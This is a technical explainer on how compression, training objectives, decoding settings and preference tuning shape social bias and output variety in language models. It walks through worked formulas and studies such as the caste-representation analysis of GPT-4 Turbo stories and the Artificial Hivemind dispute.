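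Compressing language models does not shift their bias in a consistent direction. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) ran the BBQ questions on compressed models and found little change in the combined bias score, but large changes for individual groups. One way of quantising Llama 2 13B raised the score for age by 9.4 and lowered it for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. Compression is therefore a reason to repeat the bias tests for each group, since it is hard to predict which group will be worse off.

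### Rare facts in language models

A language model's training objective averages over words rather than people, so what the model learns about a group depends on how often that group's names, customs and places appear in text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on what happens to rare facts. A fact's expected effect on the model's parameters during training is proportional to how often it appears. A fact that appears 10 times in the training text has about a thousandth of the effect of one that appears 10,000 times, and updates from more common material may overwrite it between appearances.

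A model that has not stored a rare fact can still keep its loss low with a generic guess. In the survey's example, it may predict that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. This can be quite accurate as a probability, since most people there were peasants, but it is false for a particular person who was not one. People whose lives are poorly documented are more likely to receive such answers. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which models accurately ranked the popularity of US holidays but did much worse for regions with less text online, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

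The tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces before training, puts rare languages at a further disadvantage. Developers usually fit it to a collection that is mostly English, so a common English word stays whole while a word from a language with little text breaks into many fragments, which makes its meaning harder to learn.

Model size affects the learning of rare facts differently from the learning of misleading cues. According to the survey, models with limited capacity learn general rules at the expense of individual facts, and larger models lose fewer of the rare ones. Memorising is the right way to learn a name or a date, because neither follows a rule, but memorising the photographs of blond men doesn't help a model recognise a blond man in a new one.

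Much of the work on rare facts shows only that errors increase as frequency falls, which could be due to a shortage of text rather than a fault in the training objective. In *Learning Is Not A Race*, Yang, Puli and Ranganath (2025) kept the data fixed and changed the training. They trained a small language model on strings that began with a letter, followed by 50 characters of padding, and the model had to repeat the first letter at the end. In 80% of the strings, the padding repeated the next letter of the alphabet, so "g" was followed by 50 "h"s. In the other 20%, the padding was random. The model could get the 80% right by stepping back one letter from the padding, but copying the first letter works for every string.

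The model learned the padding trick. Its loss on the easy strings fell to zero within the first pass through the data, after which they no longer affected training. The model could then either discover the general rule or memorise the hard strings one by one. With longer contexts, which packed more strings into the text the model processed at once, it tended to memorise. It then scored perfectly on the training strings and on new easy strings, but failed on many new hard ones. In some of the largest models, the worst runs did no better on new hard strings than guessing among 26 letters.

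Yang and colleagues call this unequal learning. In a harder version of the task, they added a penalty that stops a model from becoming extremely confident about some words early in training, and they began training with smaller steps. The model trained with the standard objective again fitted the training strings perfectly but failed on new ones, while the model trained with the changed method got both right. When GPT-2, an older language model, had to copy a label inserted into sentences from the King James Bible, the changed method raised accuracy from 86.3% to 98.1%. These experiments show that cross-entropy can lead a model to learn a rule that fails in a minority of cases, even when a simple rule would work for all of them. But strings with random padding are not a social group, and nobody has yet shown how much of a real gap between dialects or nationalities arises this way.

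### Would better data remove the problem?

Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues support the view that the data is to blame. When they split their simulated groups 50/50, larger models no longer harmed the former minority. They also balanced CelebA by randomly discarding photographs until all four combinations of gender and hair colour were equally common, which left 3.4% of the original data. A large model trained on those photographs with an ordinary average loss had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the photographs with extra weight for the rare groups, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Changing the mix of examples can therefore remove much of the harm when it comes from a misleading cue.

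But balancing the data changes the objective too. In the opening example, minimising average squared error on a sample that is half minority gives 0.5, the same number as minimising the worse group's error on the original data. Both methods give the minority more influence, so the data alone can't reasonably be blamed. Collecting more people in the original proportions wouldn't change the answer, because the original data contained no mistake. A balanced sample also no longer shows how common each group is, so a forecast made from it would be too high.

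Arriagada-Bruneau summarises Hooker's two conditions for fixing bias through data: developers must know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and they must have complete and reliable labels for those attributes. CelebA met both, since its photographs are labelled for gender and hair colour and the researchers already knew that the two were linked. A company that collects speech recordings may fail to meet the second condition because it has no record of its speakers' dialects.

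Balanced groups can still fare differently under a shared model. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare a separate model for each group with one model trained on everyone:

amplification = gap in error under the shared model ÷ gap in error under separate models

If models trained separately on two groups have errors of 8% and 10%, and a shared model has errors of 8% and 14%, the gap grows from 2 points to 6. The amplification is the ratio of these gaps, which is 3. The gap between the separate models reflects how much the groups differ in difficulty, so a ratio above 1 comes from learning them together. Other work uses "amplification" to compare a model's output with its training data. Subramonian and colleagues prove formulas for these errors in ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large coefficients, and check them on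 artificial data and altered images of digits. In some conditions the ratio exceeded 1 even when the groups were the same size and there was no misleading cue. Changing the strength of the penalty or stopping training earlier could reduce it. Some gaps in error remained however large the model was.

The evidence comes from simplified models, so it proves that equal numbers are not always enough, but it doesn't show that they usually fail. The ratio is also unstable when the separate models perform almost equally. When one group is very small, its own model may be poor for lack of examples, which makes the shared model look good by comparison. Still, the test is practical for a classifier that takes little compute to train, and it can reveal harm from pooling that counting examples would miss.

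Better data can therefore fix bias in some cases, but not in general. More varied examples can weaken a misleading cue or supply a missing fact, but they do not determine how training weighs one group's errors against another's.

### What to look for in the training curves

Developers normally plot the average loss during training. To see whether the objective is adding to a gap between groups, they need separate loss curves for each group on both training and held-out data, from several runs with different seeds.

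| What the curves show | What may be happening | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The minority's loss on held-back data is still falling when training ends | Training stopped once the average was good enough | Continue, and compare the groups at each saved checkpoint |
| Both groups reach nearly zero training loss, but only the majority does well on held-back data | The model has memorised minority examples, perhaps while relying on a misleading cue | Test on examples that contradict the cue, and train a smaller model or one with a stronger penalty |
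| The majority's training loss drops almost at once and the minority's declines slowly over many passes | The model has found a shortcut that works only for the majority | Start with smaller steps, and check whether the minority's loss later drops sharply, a sign that the model has found the general rule |
| The minority's training loss levels off far above the majority's | The model can't tell the groups apart or is too small, or the minority's labels contain more errors | Check the labels, add relevant inputs, and train a separate model for the minority |

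Stopping too early is easy to miss because the usual rule for ending training also relies on the average loss. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the held-out data. Between the tenth and thirtieth passes, its loss falls from 0.90 to 0.75, while the majority's rises from 0.20 to 0.21. The average rises from 0.235 to 0.237, so a program that keeps the version with the lowest average loss will choose the tenth pass over the thirtieth and discard a large improvement for the minority.

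## Tracing bias to the way a model generates text

A language model can learn exactly how often each answer appears in its training data and still give the most common answer too often, because the decoding rule can turn a modest majority in the model's probabilities into a near-total one in the text. So when a chatbot overuses the majority answer, training may have skewed its probabilities, or the decoding rule, which developers can change quickly, may be exaggerating a majority the model learned accurately.

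### Temperature and truncation

Suppose a sentence in the training text continues with "his" 60% of the time and "her" 40%, and a model has learned this perfectly. A program that generates text at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

share of "his" = 0.6<sup>1/T</sup> ÷ (0.6<sup>1/T</sup> + 0.4<sup>1/T</sup>)

At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the two numbers become 0.36 and 0.16, and "his" gets 0.36 ÷ 0.52, or 69%. The table also gives the results for a 90/10 split.

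| Decoding setting | Majority share, 60/40 split | Majority share, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | 75% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 98.8% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

Low temperatures cut the shares of small minorities by the largest proportion. In a choice between two options at a temperature of 0.5, a 40% option keeps about three-quarters of its share, while a 10% option keeps about an eighth.

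Many programs also truncate, or discard the least likely words before choosing one. Under the common top-p rule, the program keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p, say 90%. If the next word is a character's religion and the four options have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the first three add up to 95%, so the program drops the fourth. That religion will never appear at this point in a story, even at a temperature of 1.

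Decoding at a low temperature favors the most probable individual words, however, and a group's probability may be spread over many words. Suppose a model gives Hindu names a total probability of 60%, divided evenly among ten names, and gives the other 40% to a single Muslim name. At a temperature of 0.5, the ten Hindu names have a combined weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the Muslim name has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the Muslim name appears 82% of the time. Testers can't predict from the temperature alone which group will gain, so they have to count groups in the generated text.

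*Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) points out that an ordinary language model at a temperature of 1 draws exactly from its own probabilities, so decoding affects who appears in its text only through temperature and truncation. In diffusion language models, which start with a blank passage and can fill in words in any order, decoding also affects who appears in other ways. One of them, LLaDA, gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but its default decoding rule produced one in only 21% of stories. Across 60 occupations, a 10-point difference in the model's probabilities became, on average, an 18-point difference in its stories.

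### Births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. The prompts named no religion or caste, though half asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers read the stories, recorded the religion or caste depicted in each, and compared the totals with Indian population figures.

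The Indian government recognises three disadvantaged categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the General castes, the socially dominant group. In stories generated from a plain request, General castes appeared far more often than their share of the population. The excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh for birth stories, and from 23 in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh for death stories. Each figure comes from 100 stories, with a margin of error of at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

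Seth and colleagues then pasted the earlier stories into the prompt and asked for "another" story or "a different" one. In birth stories, asking for "another" pushed General castes below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but left them above it in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh. Asking for "a different" story brought the caste shares in the Rajasthan stories close to the real ones, but General castes remained overrepresented in the other three states.

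Religious representation was harder to change. Stories from plain requests overrepresented Hindus in every state and for every ritual, and in every state except Odisha they did so however the request was worded. In Odisha, the new requests produced more characters from tribal communities, but the stories tended to call them "tribal" without naming a tribe. GPT-4 Turbo also invented caste names more often for Odisha (18.2%) than for Uttar Pradesh (2.4%). A tester who only counted groups would record an improvement in Odisha and miss the poor quality of the portrayals.

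### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which even a slight majority in the training data becomes nearly all of the output. If so, collecting more varied data might not help much. Their stories fit this explanation, but also a simpler one.

Measuring how much a model amplifies bias requires knowing how often each group appears in its training data. Suppose General castes are 25% of a state's people but 82% of the characters in a model's stories, a gap of 57 points. If they are also 82% of the characters in the training text, the model has added nothing to the gap. If they are 50% of those characters, it has added 32 points. OpenAI has not published GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so nobody outside the company can tell which case applies. Census figures can't replace that data, because people with more education and money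 have always written, and appeared in, more than their share of text. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the model is probably drawing on its training data and that population shares are only an approximation.

They do make one argument about the data. Muslims make up 14% of India's population, and plenty of digitised text is by or about them, so their near-absence from the stories seems too extreme for a shortage of data to explain. This is suggestive, but the relevant measure is how often Muslims appear in passages similar to the requested stories, such as English stories about a birth in Rajasthan, and that share could be far below 14%.

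The paper attributes the skew to the model's tendency to produce whatever is statistically likely, but this explanation is also doubtful. Always picking the most likely word could create such a skew, but the researchers used a temperature of 1, so the skew was probably already in GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities. It could have come from the training text, next-word training, or later preference tuning, which can also concentrate probability on fewer choices.

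The wedding stories complicate the picture further. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about marriages between caste categories much more often than they happen in India. The rates were close to what would result from choosing the bride's and groom's categories independently, which is

rate of mixed marriages = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is each category's share of the population. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, for example, 62% of couples would be mixed. A model in which the winner really took everything would marry General castes to each other nearly every time. Many of the mixed couples appeared in stories about love overcoming social barriers, so a taste for that plot may also have raised the rate.

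GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and no one appears to have repeated the study on a current model. StereoTales (Le Jeune et al.) tested newer models, but its prompts specified a trait of the main character, so the results don't show who appears by default. For now, the Indian stories are good evidence that one widely used model left out disadvantaged groups, but only weak evidence that it exaggerated the patterns in its data.

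### How often two answers match

A different way to look for a winner-take-all effect is to train a model on answers whose true shares are known. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) did this using collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If p<sub>a</sub> is the probability of answer a, then

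C(p) = Σ p<sub>a</sub>²

For a 60/40 split, the collision probability C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Generating at a temperature of 0.2 raises it to 0.79. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should represent, here 0.79 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.5. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied. At a ratio of 2, the model effectively has half as many different answers as the people do.

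Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model can't be badly collapsed if it fits its target closely. Where p is the true distribution and q the model's,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest possible value. The proof has three steps:

1. C is the probability of an event, that two answers match. The gap in C therefore can't exceed the total variation distance between pairs of answers from p and pairs from q, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.
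2. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance to the square root of half the divergence between the pairs.
3. The divergence between pairs of independent answers is twice the divergence between single answers, so the half and the two cancel.

On the 60/40 split, a model that gives 69/31 has a divergence of 0.019. The bound allows a gap of up to 0.14, and the actual gap is 0.05.

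Next-word training lowers cross-entropy, so a model that gets close enough to the lowest possible value must also get close to the right amount of variety. This rules out the strongest version of the winner-take-all view, that the training objective turns a slight majority into a near-total one no matter how well the model fits.

With limited data, a model can still collapse. Suppose the true split is 50/50, but chance variation in the training sample leads half the models to learn 60/40 and the other half 40/60. The models are right on average, yet each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Random errors of this kind always increase concentration. A systematic error can increase or decrease it. For example, a model that starts with nearly equal probabilities for everything is too varied until it learns what is common. Skobelev and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained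 thousands of small models on artificial languages.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

The researchers then asked four small chat models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each, to answer questions from three opinion surveys, two American and one international, as a member of a stated demographic group. They read the probabilities of the listed answers directly, so decoding did not affect the results. For comparison, they calculated how often two real respondents from the same group gave the same answer.

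Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios of 0.99 to 1.10. After fine-tuning on the largest set of survey answers, every model's median was between 0.99 and 1.02 on every survey. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring all the medians within 10% of the human level. But fine-tuning on a little data could raise the ratio, as it did for Qwen3.5-2B on the General Social Survey, where the ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it came back down.

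The researchers repeated the experiment with computer programs that people had written to solve assigned problems, measuring how similar pairs of programs were. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models wrote programs that were too uniform, and both Qwen models wrote programs that were too varied. Fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If people split 60/40 and the model splits 40/60, both have a collision probability of 0.52. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had nearly the right amount of variety, but in a typical case almost a third or more of its answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Fine-tuning fixed much of this, reducing the typical share of misplaced answers to between 6% and 11% across the models and surveys.

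These results are consistent with the Indian stories. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from the people they wanted to represent, whereas OpenAI presumably didn't train GPT-4 Turbo to match the caste distribution of Uttar Pradesh. Their experiment shows that a skew like the one in the stories isn't inevitable, and that training on examples from the right population can remove it. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 Turbo amplified a skew in its own training data.

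### Where the bound says nothing

The guarantee is weakest for small groups, the people most at risk. Suppose a group supplies 1% of the contexts in a dataset, and a model's average cross-entropy is only 0.01 nats above the minimum. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.) The bound limits the average gap in collision probability to √0.01, or 0.1. But the model may fit the other 99% perfectly and make all its errors on the small group. The group's excess is then 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 nat, and the bound allows a gap of √1 = 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the gap for this group.

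A model with an excess loss of 1 nat can still collapse severely onto a group's most common answer. If the group's members split 60/40 on a question, the model could give the more common answer 98% of the time and stay under 1 nat. A developer who saw only the average loss would have no reason to suspect this.

The survey experiment doesn't fill the gap, because its main test included only combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents. Its headline figures are also medians, so they don't show how the worst-served groups fared. The researchers ran further checks on people whose answers they had kept out of training, with as few as five answers per combination. The medians stayed within 8% of the human level, but five answers give very little information about any one group.

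Long texts weaken the bound too, because the excess adds up from word to word. An excess of 0.01 nats per word reaches 1 nat after 100 words, and the Indian stories were meant to be 500 words long. Developers can still apply the bound to a single choice, such as the word that names a character's caste, if they can measure the excess at that word.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known evidence that chatbots lack variety also has a problem with reference points. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. It measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above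 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The temperature was 1, so low temperature can't explain this, although a top-p setting of 0.9 removed some of the rarer words.

Two good answers to the same request are bound to have something in common, so a score of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. The original study compared its scores with those for answers to different requests, which share almost nothing and scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a harder comparison, with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same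 request, but a real effect remains, since the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

The two teams also disagree about the study's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models fell into two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted 2,150 answers from the original study by what they compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons appeared in small numbers. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the corrected figures show hardly any more variety. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on 15 mostly newer models. On the original study's measure, those models were no more varied than the old ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 across the topics.

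Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a decoding rule meant to increase variety, but 61.2% of the pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that the remedy has to come from training, partly because relying on decoding leaves users to choose the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, and that rewording the request, which takes almost no effort, does raise measured variety.

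Neither paper measured how varied people's answers are, and people have been comparing time to a river for thousands of years. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supplied this comparison with 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered:

| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, run twice | 0.857 |
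| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, because the study couldn't ask one person the same question 50 times. In that comparison, the models were more alike than the people by 0.093, less than half the gap between one model and many people. The larger gap still matters if millions of people who would have given different answers all consult the same chatbot.

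Davey and colleagues found the gap between one model and different people in all 13 languages even when they counted shared four-character strings, so the gap doesn't depend on embeddings. It barely changed when they cut every answer to 500 characters to correct for the models' longer answers. Models also tended to give less varied answers in the languages they translated into best, so better language skills may not solve the problem. The study had only about three human answers per prompt, covered no South Asian languages, and tested 23 models, all open-weight.

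These models' answers are therefore more alike than people's, though by less than the first study implied. None of the three papers compares a model's answers with its training data. Similarity scores also can't show which groups are missing, since a hundred wedding stories could differ in plot, wording and setting and still all be about General-caste Hindus.

### Checking one's own model

Developers who have their training data can separate the effects of training and decoding by measuring the same share at three points. In this example, the model writes stories about engineers, and the product generates text at a temperature of 0.5:

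| Where to measure | How | Stories with a male engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Count a sample of similar passages | 60% |
| The model's own probabilities | Generate at temperature 1 with no truncation | 66% |
| The finished product | Generate with the product's settings | 79% |

The model's probabilities are 6 points above the data, and decoding adds another 13 points. Raising the temperature would remove most of the excess here, but retraining the model to match the data perfectly would still leave the share at 69% at the product's settings.

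The sample has to resemble the text the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for short stories about engineers, a sample of every sentence that mentions engineers is a poor reference, because news reports and job advertisements may have different shares from stories. The model also has to generate enough texts. The margin of error on a share near 60% is about 3 percentage points with a thousand stories but about 10 with a hundred, which is too wide to detect a 6-point rise.

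If the whole difference depends on one word, developers can read that word's probability instead of generating stories. They have to add up the probabilities of all the words that would identify a group, including names, or they will repeat the error in the example of the ten Hindu names.

When there are many possible answers, a collision ratio is useful alongside the shares because it summarizes the loss of variety in one number. Developers should calculate both measures separately for prompts about each small group, since an average over all prompts can hide a collapse in variety in 1% of them.

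Outside testers rarely have the training data. If the service lets them change the temperature, they can still measure how much skew decoding adds by comparing outputs at the product's settings with outputs at a temperature of 1. To measure the remaining skew, they need another reference, such as a survey or a census, and should report the result as a gap from that reference, not as amplification. If developers find that outputs at a temperature of 1 are already more skewed than the training data, they can next compare copies of the model saved before and after preference tuning.

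## Tracing bias to training on human preferences

If 55% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer answer A to answer B, a model that started out equally likely to give either can end up giving A 88% of the time after preference tuning. Next-word training would not do this, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the shares in its data. At the usual settings, the preference-tuning objective turns small majorities among raters into large ones in the model's output, even if the raters are a fair sample and choose carefully.

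### From paired answers to a reward

Developers first collect raters' choices between pairs of answers from a model, then fit a reward, a score for each answer, to those choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the rewards r(A) and r(B) should satisfy

p = e<sup>r(A)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

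which is the same as r(A) − r(B) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. An 80% majority produces a reward gap of 1.39, and a 51% majority a gap of 0.04.

Finally, the developers adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(tuned model‖starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting one. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. β sets the penalty's strength, and Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. The best possible result under DPO is the same as under this objective.

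### How 55% becomes 88%

With only two possible answers, let s be the starting model's probability of A and q the tuned model's. The developers are then maximising

q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) − β [q ln(q/s) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

This curve has a single peak, where its slope is zero:

r(A) − r(B) = β [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(s/(1 − s))]

Replacing the reward gap with ln[p/(1 − p)] and solving for the odds of A gives

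q/(1 − q) = s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)]<sup>1/β</sup>

In other words, the best policy gives an answer a weight proportional to its starting probability times p<sup>1/β</sup>. At a β of 0.1, the raters' shares go to the tenth power, and at 0.01 to the hundredth. From an even start, the results are:

| Raters who prefer A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
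| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The penalty is too weak to stop this. With an 80% majority, moving from an even split to always answering A raises the average reward by 0.69, while the penalty at a β of 0.1 is 0.07. With a 51% majority, the same move would raise the reward by 0.02, which is less than the penalty, so the model stops at answering A 60% of the time.

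Removing the penalty would make the bias worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51% majority would become 100%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy.

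A stronger penalty has a different drawback because it keeps the model closer to its starting point. If the model starts at 90/10 and the raters are evenly split, it stays at 90/10 for any β. Xiao and colleagues stress that this inherited bias remains even with a perfect reward. Preference tuning can also overturn a majority pattern. From the same start, if 65% of raters prefer the rarer answer, tuning with a β of 0.1 raises that answer's probability from 10% to 98%.

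### What the result assumes

The formula describes the ideal solution, which real training may not reach. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to where it started. A model may also be unable to represent the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, where the ideal solution keeps the starting model's variety among valid answers. It argues that when the model can't represent that solution, a small β pushes it towards a narrower set of valid answers. Actual sharpening can therefore be milder or more severe than the table suggests.

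The formula also assumes an exact reward, but one score per answer can't describe people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that such a score describes a "mythical user". Suppose 60% of people rate answer A at 6 out of 10 and answer B at 5, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 to 40. With a β of 0.1, a model that gave the two answers equally often before tuning then gives A 98% of the time. Yet average satisfaction is 3.6 with A and 7 with B. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices reveal something about the strength of their preferences. They prove that even then, RLHF and DPO can fall far short of the best achievable average satisfaction.

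Finally, p is the share of raters who prefer A, and the raters may not resemble the population. Suppose 60% of a majority group and 20% of a minority group prefer A. If the minority supplies a tenth of the ratings, p is 56% and the tuned model gives A 92% of the time. If it supplies half, p falls only to 40%, but the model gives A just 2% of the time.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

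Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse in 2024 for the extreme case, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, the unpredictability of the model's answers. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e<sup>r</sup>, so an 80% majority stays at 80% regardless of the starting model.

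In its pure form, the remedy failed on one of their two models, the small OPT-1.3B, where it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, from about 7 to 2,344. An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability over possible strings of words, most of which are gibberish. The researchers therefore restricted the bonus to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

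They tuned OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with both the standard method and the restricted remedy, then measured how far each model's preferences between pairs of answers diverged from the reward model's. The remedy reduced this divergence from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT and, at a β of 1, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama. At a β of 0.1, which developers use in practice, Llama's divergence fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33.

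These figures compare the models with a reward model, not with people. The remedy brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences but did not make their text more varied. Measured entropy fell in every setting the researchers reported, perhaps because the remedy concentrated the models on answers above the likelihood threshold.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues start from the observation that the usual penalty does two jobs. One part encourages variety, and the other keeps the model close to its starting point, but both have the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety its own weight, α. The best policy then gives an answer a weight proportional to

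(starting probability)<sup>β/α</sup> × p<sup>1/α</sup>

With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a model that starts evenly split between two answers ends up giving one of them 80% of the time if 80% of raters prefer it. If the model starts at 90/10 and raters are evenly split, it ends at about 55/45. The starting model therefore has much less influence than it would under a stronger ordinary penalty.

The researchers tuned a version of Mistral-7B with DPO and with their own method, Soft Preference Learning, and collected 16 answers to each of 500 requests. They compared three measures of variety with three of quality. On all nine combinations, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature, and on six it also beat DPO with other decoding rules. High temperatures quickly filled DPO's answers with broken words because they raise the chance of an unlikely token at every step.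 Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers.

Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts, the model solved 58.3% of the hardest grade-school problems using the new method, 48.8% using DPO and 54.1% using DPO at a higher temperature. Plain DPO generally did better on easier problems. When the researchers added the min-p decoding rule, the results on hard problems were mixed, so part of the benefit may be available without retraining.

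The evidence on social views is thinner. The researchers collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and found that their method produced a wider range of positions than plain DPO. They did not compare that range with a survey, so the test does not show proportional representation. If a model started out equally likely to express either of two views, their setting, an α of 0.2, would still turn an 80% majority among raters into 99.9% of the model's answers. An α of 1 would match the raters' shares, but they found that quality declined as α approached that value.

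### Raters' taste for typical text

Preference tuning can reinforce a model's existing tendencies even when raters have no opinion on the matter in question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar, easily processed text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which an untuned language model gave a higher probability.

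If w is the weight that raters put on typicality, the best policy gives an answer a weight proportional to

(starting probability)<sup>1 + w/β</sup> × e<sup>quality/β</sup>

When two answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates w at 0.57 using one untuned model and 0.65 using another. At a β of 0.1, a w of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7, which would turn a 60/40 split into 94/6.

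That calculation holds only for one-token answers, because the researchers estimated w from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the same estimate gives an exponent of about 1.06, which would hardly change a 60/40 split. The ratings are good evidence of a preference for typical text, but its effect on long answers is much less certain.

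Some of this taste may also be a reasonable preference for clear writing, which a correctness score doesn't measure. The study did not test portrayals of social groups, but if stories about male engineers are more typical, raters could favour them slightly without caring about the engineer's gender, and tuning would then increase the skew.

### Which stage reduces variety

Before preference tuning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. A comparison of the finished assistant with the original model can't separate the two stages. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage. The researchers collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes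 below are percentages of the original model's variety:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before DPO. Think was trained on examples from only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to this. However, they did not isolate the effect of the examples, and Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

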